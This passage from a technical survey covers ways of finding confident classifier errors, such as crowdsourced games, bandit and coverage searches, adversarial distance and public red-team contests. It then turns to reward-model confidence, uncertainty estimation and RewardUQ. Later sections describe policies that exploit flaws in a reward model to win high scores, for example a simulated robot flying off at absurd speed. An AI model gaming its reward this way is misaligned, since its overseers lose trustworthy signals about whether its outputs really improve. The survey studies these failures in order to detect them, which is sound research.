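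The final revision tied players' pay to the classifier's confidence in its errors. A player who fooled the classifier when its confidence was close to 100% earned the full 50 cents, and one who fooled it at 75% earned proportionally less. Players also earned a small bonus for finding pages that the classifier labeled correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated only 60% likely to be hateful.

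The team compared the game with a standard check, *stratified sampling*, in which inspectors take the same number of pages from each range of classifier scores. Stratified sampling finds more errors than plain random sampling because it includes more pages that the classifier is unsure about.

| Classifier | Errors in the stratified sample | Errors among pages submitted in the game |
|---|---|---|
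| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |

The two columns are not quite comparable. Players saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so they could drop any page it classified correctly, and the table doesn't count the dropped pages. The inspectors could also have raised their percentage by sampling more low-confidence pages, but they would then have found fewer unknown unknowns.

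The classifier's confidence in its errors is better evidence in the game's favor. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Most errors in the stratified sample were close to the decision boundary.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the players had found isolated errors or whole groups of similar pages that the classifier got wrong. They trained a new model only on the players' finds, to distinguish offensive pages from harmless ones, and tested it on finds they had held back. It did well, so the errors must have had something in common. A model trained on the stratified sample did less well, and each model did poorly on the other's pages, so the game and the sample had evidently found different kinds of error. Part of the consistency may come from the players, however, since someone who has been paid 50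 cents for one page has a reason to look for more like it.

The team left open the harder question of whether such finds can repair the classifier. Giving a model many extra examples of its worst mistakes can ruin it, much as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from the rest. Yet boosting, a successful family of training methods, works by giving extra weight to the examples the current model gets wrong.

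### Partitions and a bandit

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the search to an algorithm and left people only the job of labelling what it picks. Their setting is that of a customer who has bought a classifier as a black box. The customer can see the class and the confidence that it returns for each input, but not its workings or its training data. A person, whom they call the oracle, can give the true label of any input, up to a budget of $B$ labels. The search covers only the inputs that the classifier has assigned to one critical class $c$ with a confidence above a threshold, which they set at 0.65. Checking the input $x_t$ at step $t$ earns a utility of

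$$u(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[\,o(x_t) \neq c\,] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x_t),$$

where $o(x_t)$ is the oracle's label, the first term is 1 for an unknown unknown and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how much the oracle's time matters. In their experiments $\gamma$ was 0.2. Every image cost 1 to check, so an image that turned out to be an error earned 0.8 and any other lost 0.2. For text, the cost rose with the number of words.

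The method assumes that unknown unknowns cluster in particular parts of the input space, as the white dogs do in the cat-and-dog example, and that the features available to the search can describe those clusters. If either assumption fails, finding one error does not help find the next, and no algorithm can do better than blind search.

The first stage divides the inputs into groups. The algorithm starts from a long list of candidate patterns, each a short combination of conditions such as "contains *moving* and does not contain *plot*". It gives each pattern a weight, which is lower when the pattern's members have similar features and similar confidence and differ from the members of other patterns. Shorter patterns also get lower weights because they are easier for a person to read. Choosing the best set of patterns that covers every input is computationally intractable, so the algorithm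 builds the set greedily, repeatedly adding the pattern that covers the most uncovered inputs relative to its weight.

The second stage decides which group to check next. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, which takes its name from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that he has hardly tried. Here each group is a machine and each label is a coin. After checking one input from every group, the algorithm picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

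$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}},$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the average utility from the group so far and $N_i$ is the number of checks made in it. Suppose one group has averaged 0.4 over 40 checks and another 0.3 over 10. The square roots are 0.44 and 0.88, so the algorithm picks the second group, whose average is lower but much less certain.

Each input is checked only once, so a group eventually runs out of inputs, unlike a slot machine, which can be played indefinitely. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give less weight to old answers, both in the average and in the counts $N_i$. An answer's weight is the number of unchecked inputs left in the group now, divided by the number left when the answer came in. For example, an answer that came in when the group had 80 unchecked inputs counts half once only 40 remain.

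They tested the method on four problems and deliberately created unknown unknowns in each. For two collections of film-related sentences, they removed subgroups of one class from the training data. For photographs, they trained only on black dogs and on cats that were not black. For Amazon reviews, they trained on electronics and tested on books. The budget was 20% of the inputs in the search.

To see whether the errors clustered, they measured the entropy of the errors' distribution over the groups, which is zero if one group holds all the errors and highest if every group holds the same number. The entropy was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. For comparison, errors spread evenly over eight groups have an entropy of 3 bits, and reducing that by a third gives 2 bits, the entropy of errors spread evenly over four groups. A bandit can exploit this clustering, though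 it still has to look in several places.

They scored each bandit algorithm by its *regret*, the utility it lost compared with always checking the group with the highest expected utility. Theirs had the lowest regret on three of the four problems. On the Amazon reviews, an existing algorithm that gradually discounts all old answers did slightly better. The full method also beat random checking, checking the least confident predictions first, and checking the inputs least like the training data, even though the last of these used training data that the bandit did not have. In the photographs, the bandit repeatedly chose groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely chose white cats.

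These results support the method where its assumptions hold, but removing a subgroup from the training data almost guarantees that the errors will cluster. The Amazon reviews are a more natural test because nobody chose which books the classifier would get wrong. The new bandit algorithm no longer performed best on those reviews.

### What a discovered error is worth

The bandit's utility counts errors, so a tenth misclassified white chihuahua adds as much as the first sign of a new problem. Bansal and Weld object that an error almost identical to one already found adds little, that tightly clustered errors show less about the extent of a blind spot than scattered ones, and that an error on a very unusual input matters less than one in a region full of ordinary inputs. When they ran the best possible bandit policy on cat and dog photographs, the first five errors it found were mostly tabby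 cats near a cage.

Their alternative rewards a set of checks by how much of the data its errors "cover":

$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S}\, \text{sim}(x, q)$$

Here $x$ runs over all the inputs in the search, $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence, $S$ is the set of errors found so far, and sim is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart. Suppose one blind spot has six inputs and another has four, confidence is 0.9 on all of them, and similarity is 1 within a blind spot and 0 between the two. The first error found in the larger blind spot is worth 5.4 and a second is worth nothing, while the first error found in the smaller one is worth 3.6.

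The value of a new find can only shrink as the set of finds grows. This property, *submodularity*, means that if the locations of all the errors were known, a greedy search would come within a constant factor of the best possible set. In practice they aren't known, so the search multiplies the expected gain in coverage from each input by an estimate of the chance that the input is an error. That estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and moves towards the observed error rate in the input's cluster. For example, if the estimate starts at 0.1 and this starting value counts as much as five checks, finding three errors in the cluster's first five checks raises it to (0.5 + 3)/10 = 0.35.

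On versions of the same four problems, this search achieved between 24% and 46% more coverage utility than the bandit. On average it reached 60.9% of the utility of the greedy search that was given the answers, with a low of 48% on the photographs. The comparison with the bandit favours the new method because the bandit was not designed to maximise coverage, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge. It is more telling that the bandit also did worse than checking the least confident predictions first.

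Maurer and Bennette then repeated the experiment with 1,000 random subsets of each dataset and 100 checks per search. Contrary to Bansal and Weld's result, checking the least confident predictions achieved more coverage than the coverage search on all four datasets. They attribute this to the formula, in which $c_x$ is the confidence of the inputs that an error covers, not of the error itself. A search can therefore score well by finding easy, low-confidence errors near confident predictions.

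Their broader objection, that errors at the rate the confidence implies reveal no fault, has most force at the threshold these searches use. A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong in 35% of its predictions at a confidence of 0.65, and a search that stays close to the threshold will look productive on any classifier. They propose a utility borrowed from the problem of where to build warehouses, which should be valuable sites but also close to the customers:

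$$W = \sum_{q \in S} \log\frac{1}{1 - c_q} \;-\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \min_{q \in S} d(x, q)$$

The first term rewards each error according to its own confidence $c_q$. If the confidences are accurate, finding an error among predictions at confidence $c$ takes $1/(1-c)$ checks on average, which is 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The reward is the natural logarithm of this number, so it doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The second term subtracts the average distance $d$ between each of the $n$ inputs and the nearest error found, which encourages the search to spread out. The search predicts the chance of an error with a logistic regression on the features and the confidence, instead of using error rates within clusters.

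Since each search maximises its own utility, they needed a neutral way to compare them. They adapted a statistic with which hospitals compare deaths with the number expected from the patients' initial risk. This is the *standardised discovery ratio* (SDR), the measure behind the Welsh-page example earlier:

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - c_q)},$$

where $Q$ is the set of inputs checked. The two collections of sentences gave all the searches similar ratios, because there the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, where any search will look. On the photographs, the median SDR of the warehouse-style search was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and low-confidence sampling.

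### Images that change class too easily

All these searches treat a confident prediction as a point with neighbours. Bennette and colleagues instead test each prediction by altering the image. A classifier that relies on a superficial feature, such as pale fur, may be very confident in a prediction that a small change to the image would overturn. Their algorithm uses only the classifier's answers. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier assigns to another class and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping it in that other class. The average difference per pixel between the final image and the original measures how hard the prediction is to overturn.

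Confident predictions are usually harder to overturn, so the search corrects for that. It fits a smooth curve $F$ that gives the expected change at each confidence, and scores each image by its *adversarial distance*:

$$\text{AdvDist}(x) = \text{change needed for } x \;-\; F(c_x)$$

The oracle then checks the images with the lowest scores, whose predicted class changed more easily than expected from the classifier's confidence. Calculating the scores requires no true labels, but the classifier has to process many altered versions of every image.

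The team compared five searches on three image problems, each with 1,000 random subsets of 2,000 images and 50 checks per search. On the cat and dog photographs, the adversarial-distance search had found four times the expected number of errors after 20 checks and still more than twice the expected number after 50, while the other searches stayed close to the expected number. A second classifier, trained to tell men from women in colour photographs, was tested on greyscale ones, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 81%. Every search found more errors than expected on this problem because the classifier was overconfident almost everywhere, but the adversarial-distance search still found the most relative to expectation.

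However, low-confidence sampling and the coverage search both found more errors than the bandit, and so did better on the bandit's own measure. They also chose predictions with lower confidence, where errors are common anyway. All five methods covered the data about equally well, although Bansal and Weld had worried that a search would get stuck in one region with many errors.

The published rankings therefore depend heavily on what counts as success:

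| Search | What it rewards | Result on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit (Lakkaraju and colleagues) | Each error equally, less the cost of checking | Best in their own tests; behind low-confidence sampling in Bennette and colleagues' |
| Coverage (Bansal and Weld) | Errors that represent many confident predictions | Best in their own tests; behind low-confidence sampling in Maurer and Bennette's |
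| Warehouse-style (Maurer and Bennette) | Confident errors that are spread out | Ahead of low-confidence sampling on two datasets of four |
| Adversarial distance (Bennette and colleagues) | Errors beyond the number that confidence implies | Best in their own tests on all three datasets |

For a firm that already sends its low-confidence predictions to a reviewer, the discovery ratio is the most useful of these measures because it adjusts for the errors that the confidence scores already predict. But it varies widely in small searches. Fifty checks at a confidence of 0.99 should find half an error on average, so finding just one by chance gives a ratio of 2. The averages over 1,000 runs smooth out this noise, but a developer who runs the search only once will still face it.

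### People who contradict the classifier's rules

An algorithm that picks examples from a fixed collection can't find a kind of error that the collection doesn't contain. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines algorithmic and human search by having an algorithm guide people who can also write new examples.

One method first learns short rules that imitate the classifier's confident predictions. For a classifier that judges film reviews, one rule might be that a review is positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". A worker then sees a review that fits the rule and that the classifier confidently calls positive. If the review is actually negative, the worker reports an unknown unknown. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite it to be negative while still fitting the rule, for example as "The best part was the car park." If the classifier confidently calls the new version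 positive too, the worker has created an unknown unknown. A worker who can't think of a rewrite may reject the task.

Each action subtracts a fixed amount from utility, and each discovery adds 1. A bandit algorithm separately estimates how often each rule's existing examples are errors and how often workers' rewrites fool the classifier, then chooses the most promising rule. On film reviews, food reviews and text messages that might be spam, the method achieved 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% more utility than Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit. Both the existing examples and the rewrites contributed substantially.

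The bandit part seems to have mattered least, because choosing the rules at random worked about as well. Showing workers a rule greatly improved the results on two of the three datasets. The exception was film reviews, where the rules imitated the classifier poorly (60.7% precision). The gain therefore seems to come mostly from telling people what the classifier relies on. A rewritten review that makes the classifier fail may be one that nobody would ever write, but the utility counts it the same as a review from the test data.

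Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, object that rewriting works for text, but few people can produce a photograph to order. They add that searches by partition will miss errors scattered thinly across many groups. Their example of a confident error is a classifier trained on zebras, birds and trains that labels an aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

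Han and colleagues' method compares two measures of how similar images are. One is based on the network's features and the other on the nouns people use to describe each image. An aeroplane may be close to birds in the network's features but close to other aeroplanes in people's descriptions. The images on which the two measures disagree most are the most likely to be unknown unknowns. The method has people label these images, adds them to the training data, retrains the classifier and repeats. Han and colleagues report that this finds errors efficiently and turns some unknown unknowns into known unknowns, which the retrained classifier still gets wrong but with low confidence.

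The cost is easy to underestimate because the experiment used an existing collection with five written captions for every image. Someone who has described a picture of an aeroplane has more or less labelled it, so if a developer had to commission the captions, labelling every image directly might be cheaper.

### A public contest

Google ran a search of this kind in 2021 as an open contest called CATS4ML. Participants looked through Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs labelled mostly by machine, for pictures that the machine had labelled wrongly. Google Research wanted ordinary photographs that people could interpret reliably, not images altered to deceive a network. Participants earned points when human raters disagreed with the average score of several models, so a picture of bagels could earn points if the models classified them as doughnuts.

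Ten people entered, submitting 10,668 different image-label pairs, which Parrish, Hao and colleagues analysed in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (2024). Nineteen raters in the United States, India and Canada judged every pair, and another fourteen judged most of them again. The team accepted a label as right or wrong only if at least 66% of the ratings agreed. The ratings for 38.5% of the pairs did not reach that threshold. Whether a drawing of a bird counts as a bird, for example, depends on what the question means, so a model that answers it confidently has not clearly made an error.

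That left 6,564 clear pairs, which the team gave to six image models:

| Models that were wrong | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,784 | 27.2% |
| One to three | 3,211 | 48.9% |
| Four or five | 859 | 13.1% |
| All six | 710 | 10.8% |

These counts imply that the models were wrong on about 35% of the clear pairs on average. If each had been wrong on a random 35%, all six would have failed together on about 12 pairs, not 710. Some pairs are harder than others, which accounts for part of the difference. All six models were also variants of one design. The most common cause of error was a resemblance between the object and what the label named, as when a model took a bat for a bird.

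CATS4ML is good evidence that a few motivated people can find thousands of errors that several models share. It is weaker evidence about unknown unknowns in the strict sense, because its counts show whether each model disagreed with people, not how confident the model was. Google later used the same approach for image-generating models. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a contest to find innocent-looking requests that lead to harmful images, including a round for communities in sub-Saharan Africa.

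### From single errors to descriptions

A list of 710 photographs doesn't show what to fix. *Slice discovery* methods look for a group of inputs, or slice, on which a classifier does unusually badly, and try to describe it. Unlike the bandit, they usually start with data that people have already labelled, so all the errors are known and the methods only have to find what the errors have in common. Domino, a well-known 2022 method, uses a network that places images and phrases in the same feature space. It groups images with similar content, true labels and predictions, then finds the phrase closest to each group that has many errors. For the pale dogs it might return "a white dog".

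Any method that examines many groups of inputs will find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a classifier errs at random on 5% of its inputs and a method examines 1,000 separate groups of 20. About 16 of those groups will contain four or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 20%. A developer can guard against this by collecting new examples that fit a group's description and checking whether the classifier fails on those too.

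*What Should You Know?* goes further for networks that recognise scenes by asking people to list what a network should have learned about a kind of scene and, separately, to describe what it actually uses. The difference between the two describes the unknown unknowns in words. If people list a stove and a sink for "kitchen" but the network relies on white tiles, it will probably label some bathrooms as kitchens.

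*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022), which studies predictions of whether students will pass online courses, gives a reason not to stop at training a second model to flag the errors. If another model could detect the first one's unknown unknowns, developers could use it directly to improve the first. With two classes, they could reverse every prediction flagged as wrong. Unknown unknowns are therefore the errors that remain after developers have built in every detector that works. The study instead looks for typical cases that instructors can keep in mind when they read the predictions.

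Language models can now do much of the guessing about where a classifier fails. A developer gives a language model a description of the task and a few known errors, then asks it to identify what the errors have in common or to propose new inputs that should fail in the same way. The developer runs the classifier on the new inputs, and a person or another language model decides whether the answers are wrong. This amounts to Beat the Machine with a language model as the player, and developers use it on reward models as well as classifiers. A language model can try far more inputs than a paid worker, and it can rewrite a review or describe a scene for an image generator to draw.

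Its weak point is that a language model suggests failures resembling those in its training text, where hatred of dwarves may be as rare as in the classifier's training data. Using a language model to judge the answers as well adds the risk of shared errors, which Kim and colleagues measured. Checking a random sample of the judge's "correct" verdicts by hand would show how often it repeated the classifier's mistake.

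### When a search finds nothing

One confirmed error proves that a classifier can fail, but a search that finds none proves much less. How much it proves depends on the method used to select the cases checked.

Random sampling gives the clearest answer. If the error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1-p)^n$. Any rate for which this chance is below 5% is hard to reconcile with a clean sample, which leaves

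$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean checks, a developer can therefore be fairly sure that the error rate is at most 0.1%. That limit is too loose for the firm that filters hate speech, whose classifier misses one page in 20,000. A sample of 3,000 pages would contain no misses 86% of the time. To lower the limit to one in a million, the firm would have to check three million pages.

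The bandit samples at random within each group, so its results also put an upper bound on the error rate there, but it soon stops checking groups where it finds no errors. If it leaves a large group after five checks without an error, the formula gives an upper bound of 45%. Concentrating checks where it has found errors helps the bandit find more of them, but it provides little evidence that the other groups are safe.

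A search by people or language models does not give this kind of limit, because nobody knows how likely they were to try any particular input. For the same reason, the 27% of submissions that fooled the hate-speech classifier is not an estimate of its error rate. If skilled players fail to find an error for a month, that is some reassurance about the errors such players can imagine.

Even the limit from random sampling holds only for the inputs sampled. Let $P$ be the distribution that the developer sampled from and $Q$ the one that the classifier meets in use, and suppose that no input is more than $W$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$. Then

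$$\Pr_Q(\text{error}) \;\le\; W \cdot \Pr_P(\text{error}).$$

If some kinds of page become up to 20 times as common after launch, a limit of 0.1% rises to 2%. If the classifier receives pages in a language that was absent from the sample, $W$ is infinite and the 3,000 clean checks set no limit. The same can happen when inputs are selected for their scores, since the selection may favour inputs that were too rare to appear in the sample.

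## What a reward model's confidence means and how often it is misplaced

Developers select a policy's responses by their reward scores, so finding no errors in a random sample is weak evidence about the errors a reward model will make in use. The model's confidence might still give a warning, but it is less obvious what counts as confidence for a reward model than for a classifier. A classifier returns a probability with every answer, while a reward model returns a single score on no fixed scale, and getting a probability requires comparing two scores.

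### From scores to a probability

The comparison usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If a reward model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x, y)$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts a reward margin $m$ into a probability, which is one half when the margin is zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the standard way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model that already follows instructions, add a linear layer that reduces its final features to one number, and train it on preference pairs. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the sigmoid gives for the preferred response.

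The formula is the softmax for two classes, with the two scores as logits. A margin of 1 gives a probability of 73.1%, a margin of 2 gives 88.1%, and a margin of 4 gives 98.2%. At a threshold of 0.9, a confident error is a pair in which the worse response scores at least 2.2 higher than the better one.

These probabilities are predictions of what raters will choose, and raters often disagree. If three people in four prefer the first of two poems, a perfect reward model gives it a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. A model trained on little poetry might produce the same margin because it had too little data to predict the raters' choices well. The margin alone doesn't show whether a moderate probability comes from disagreement among raters (aleatoric uncertainty) or from gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty).

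Training can also push margins too high. Suppose the dataset holds only one rater's verdict on the two poems, which favours the first. A network that memorises the pair can lower its loss from 0.288 to 0.018 by raising the margin from 1.1 to 4. It then predicts that 98.2% of raters prefer the first poem, when only 75% do. Guo and colleagues found that the same incentive makes image classifiers overconfident. Developers can limit memorisation by training on each pair only once, as *RewardUQ* does.

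### What a single score shows

The loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so training leaves one constant per prompt undetermined. For any function $c(x)$, the scores

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

give the same probabilities and the same loss as the original ones. A score of 5 may belong to the worst answer to one question or the best answer to another, so it carries no confidence by itself. In practice the network has to compute these constants from the prompt, which restricts them somewhat, but nothing in the loss pushes them towards a common scale.

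Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, tested whether scores are comparable between prompts. They trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations, each rated from 1 to 4 for user satisfaction as inferred from the user's later messages. On 948 other responses, they measured how often a well-received response outscored a badly received one, regardless of whether the two answered the same prompt. Their model did significantly better than several models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Part of its lead may be due to the test responses coming from the same source as its training data and being labelled by the same procedure.

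A score becomes a measure of confidence as soon as there is a fixed response to compare it with. Let $y_0$ be a reference, such as the answer that the policy gave before training. The probability that a new response $y$ is better is

$$\sigma\bigl(r(x, y) - r(x, y_0)\bigr),$$

and the unknown constant cancels. This probability rises whenever $r(x, y)$ rises. A policy that goes from scoring 1 above the reference to scoring 4 above it goes from a predicted 73.1% chance of being better to 98.2%. The response with the highest score is therefore always the one that the reward model is surest is better than the reference.

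Training moves a policy away from responses where the reward model's low confidence would warn a developer. A developer who watches for small margins over the reference will see fewer as scores rise, whether or not the responses are improving.

Confidence means something different when the reward model compares two responses from the trained policy. Suppose both exploit the same flaw in the reward model, which scores them 9.0 and 9.2 and scores the reference 2. The reward model then gives the second response only a 55% chance of being better than the first. That low confidence is only about which of the two is better, so a developer can't tell from it that both may be worse than the reference.

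### Whether the ReLU result carries over

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier grows certain far from its training data. A similar result holds for some reward models, by the same argument.

Some reward models score lists of measurements, such as a simulated robot's position and speed. Suppose such a model is a ReLU network without normalisation. Far enough along the ray through an input $x$, its score is an affine function, so the margin over a fixed reference with score $r_0$ is

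$$\alpha \langle v, x \rangle + a - r_0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the multiplier that moves the input outwards and $v$ holds the rates at which the score changes with each measurement. If $\langle v, x \rangle$ is positive, the score grows without limit and the probability of beating the reference tends to 1. If it is negative, that probability tends to 0. The theorem's condition that no two classes change at identical rates becomes the condition that $v$ is not zero, because the reference's score doesn't change at all.

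A classifier is overconfident whether the score rises or falls along a ray. For a reward model, the harmful rays are those on which the score rises, because a policy that maximises the score has no reason to follow the ones on which it falls. For example, suppose people compared videos of a robot walking at speeds up to 2 metres per second and preferred the faster one, and the network learned to give a score of twice the speed. If a fault in the simulator lets the robot fly off at 50 metres per second, the score is 100. That is 98 more than the score of a robot walking at 1 metre per second, so the formula gives a probability of almost 1 that people would prefer the flying robot.

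Text is different. A response is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can multiply it by a growing number, and for any maximum length there are only finitely many responses. Many reward models built from language models also normalise their final features before the linear layer. Suppose there are $d$ features and the normalisation scales them to a root-mean-square size of 1. Their length as a vector is then at most $\sqrt{d}$. If $w$ is the weight vector of the linear layer, including any fixed rescaling of the features, no two responses can differ in score by more than

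$$2 \sqrt{d}\, \lVert w \rVert.$$

The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to such a model, but the bound may be too loose to prevent overconfidence. With 4,096 features and a weight vector of length 0.5, the largest possible margin is 64, which gives a probability within about $10^{-28}$ of 1. Guaranteeing that confidence never exceeds 0.99 would require a weight vector of length at most 0.036.

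This bound is derived from the architecture, so it shows only what scores the final layer could give. Real responses may never produce features that point exactly along $w$. *RewardUQ* measures the confidence of reward models on existing pairs of responses, so it doesn't test how close an unfamiliar text can get to the bound.

Normalisation also removes a possible warning sign. In the fruit classifier, the apple logit's lead was far larger on the melon than on any apple in the training data, which could have signalled that the melon was unfamiliar. Normalised features always have about the same overall size, so only their direction can distinguish an unfamiliar response. If the network has learned to ignore what makes the response unusual, even the direction may look familiar.

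Some developers bound the score itself. In Peng and colleagues' model, let $k$ run over the first three of the four levels of satisfaction. The model estimates the probability that the true level $s$ is above each one, and the score is

$$R(x, y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(s > k \mid x, y).$$

The score always lies between 1 and 4, so no response can outscore another by more than 3 points. A bad response can still score close to 4 if the model assigns values near 1 to all three probabilities.

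### Adding a measure of uncertainty

Since a margin mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, researchers have tried to estimate the epistemic part separately. The methods in *RewardUQ* give each score $r$ an uncertainty estimate $u$ and a range from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$, where the multiplier $\beta$ scales the width. Suppose two responses score 5 and 2, with $u = 0.5$ for each and $\beta = 2$. Their ranges are 4 to 6 and 1 to 3, which do not overlap, so the comparison counts as confident. With $u = 1$, the ranges are 3 to 7 and 0 to 4, which overlap, so the comparison counts as unconfident, although the margin of 3 still corresponds to a probability of 95.3%.

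Of the four methods, the one that needs the least compute trains an ensemble of small networks, called heads, on the features of one frozen language model. The average of the heads' scores is $r$ and their standard deviation is $u$. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads and can penalise each one for moving far from its random starting weights, which helps keep the heads different from one another.

The undetermined constant in the scores can make heads seem to disagree about a comparison when they agree. Suppose one head scores two responses at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 13 and 11. Both have a margin of 2 and predict the same 88.1% probability that the first response is preferred, but the standard deviation of each response's score is about 7, so the two responses' ranges overlap heavily. *RewardUQ* can add a term to the loss that pulls the scores towards zero, which reduces such false alarms.

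A second kind of ensemble gives each member its own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that modifies the layers of the language model. Adapters take more compute to train than heads, but they let the members learn different features. Heads on a frozen model can differ only in how they use the same features. If those features are the same for a correct proof and a proof with one wrong sign, each head scores both proofs equally.

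*Monte Carlo dropout* makes an ensemble from one trained network by repeatedly switching off a random selection of its features and recomputing the score each time. *RewardUQ* does this 20 times for a policy trained directly on preference pairs by direct preference optimisation. The policy has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward is a multiple of the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. With a multiplier of 0.1, a response that has become $e^{40}$ times as probable has an implicit reward of 4, up to a constant shared by all responses to the prompt.

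The fourth method, a *Bayesian linear head*, puts a probability distribution on the weights of the last layer, much as Kristiadi and colleagues did for classifiers. If $z$ is the feature vector of a response, its uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{i} (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top,$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the preferred and the rejected response in training pair $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The sum records the ways in which the training pairs differed. Suppose there are two features, length and use of rhyme, and $\lambda = 0.01$. In 1,000 training pairs the responses differed by 1 in length and not at all in rhyme. One unit of length then has an uncertainty of about 0.03, and one unit of rhyme has an uncertainty of 10.

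The method would therefore assign high uncertainty to a rhyming answer but low uncertainty to a very long one. A response with a length feature of 10, far beyond anything in training, has an uncertainty of only about 0.3. The calculation assumes that the effect of length is linear, so if raters like longer answers only up to a point, the model can be badly wrong about extreme lengths while $u$ stays low.

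### Predicting a distribution of scores

Other reward models predict a distribution for the quality of each response. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) introduces two, URM and URME, to represent uncertainty in human preferences and in the reward model itself. A common version gives each response a mean score and a variance. Larger variances move the probability of preference closer to one half. If both scores have a standard deviation of 2, a margin of 4 between the means gives a probability of about 88% instead of 98%, by the approximation Kristiadi and colleagues used.

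*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with probabilities for a fixed set of ratings. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities for two responses, the chance that the first is better is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{s} p_1(s) \sum_{t < s} p_2(t).$$

Suppose a joke is equally likely to deserve a 2 or a 9 out of 10, and a plain answer certainly deserves a 5. The joke's average rating is higher, at 5.5, but it has a 50% chance of being better than the plain answer. A wide distribution of ratings like the joke's can show that people would disagree, which a single number can't.

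However, the same paper's analysis shows that its training objective constantly pushes preferred responses towards the highest rating and rejected ones towards the lowest, just as the Bradley-Terry loss pushes their scores apart. This happens because moving a preferred response's probability up to the next rating never lowers its chance of winning, and moving a rejected response's probability down never lowers its chance of losing.

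A predicted variance is also an output of the network, so like the score, it can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Training on thousands of jokes may teach a network that people disagree about humour without teaching it how uncertain to be when it scores a legal contract. *RewardUQ* therefore treats this variance as noise in the reward, separate from the epistemic uncertainty that its four methods try to estimate.

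### What RewardUQ found

Before *RewardUQ*, most studies used one method without comparing it with others. *RewardUQ* trained all four on three collections of preference pairs, starting either from general-purpose Qwen 3 language models or from versions that other developers had trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but adapter ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were tested only up to 4 billion because of the compute they require.

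The test was *RewardBench*, a set of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. The prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety. Some of the rejected responses have subtle but verifiable faults, such as a bug in a program or an incorrect fact.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three training collections. The starting model mattered more than the method. Models that started from an existing reward model were right more often and had a better balance of confident right answers to confident errors. The difference was largest for methods that keep the language model frozen, which can use only the features it already has.

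Larger models were right more often, or at least no less often, but *RewardUQ* attributes their diminishing gains in its overall ranking to overconfidence. The rate of confident errors did fall with size, only more slowly than the rate of confident right answers rose. Here is a hypothetical case that fits this pattern, with 1,000 comparisons for each model:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
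| Confident and right | 300 | 600 |
| Confident and wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Unsure and right | 500 | 300 |
| Unsure and wrong | 160 | 65 |
| Share of errors that are confident | 20% | 35% |

The larger model makes fewer errors of every kind, but it makes a larger share of its errors with high confidence. A developer who reads only the comparisons each model is uncertain about would find 80% of the smaller model's errors and 65% of the larger model's.

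The rate of confident errors depends on how *RewardUQ* defines them. When the score ranges of two responses don't overlap, there is little uncertainty about which scores higher, but the model may still predict that many raters will prefer the other. Suppose two responses score 2.3 and 2.0, with ranges of 0.1 on either side. The comparison counts as confident, but the margin of 0.3 predicts that only 57% of raters will prefer the first response. If one rater prefers the second, the comparison counts as a confident error, even though the prediction may be accurate. This is less of a problem for *RewardBench* labels that rest on checkable faults.

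*RewardUQ* set $\beta$, which controls the width of the ranges, to 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. Doubling $\beta$ can only reduce the number of confident errors and the number of confident right answers, so each method's rates also depend on its $\beta$.

*RewardUQ* tested these reward models on fixed pairs of responses and didn't train a policy against any of them. This kept the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the many other factors that affect reinforcement learning. But the responses had not been optimized for high scores, so the study may underestimate the rates of confident error on responses that have been.

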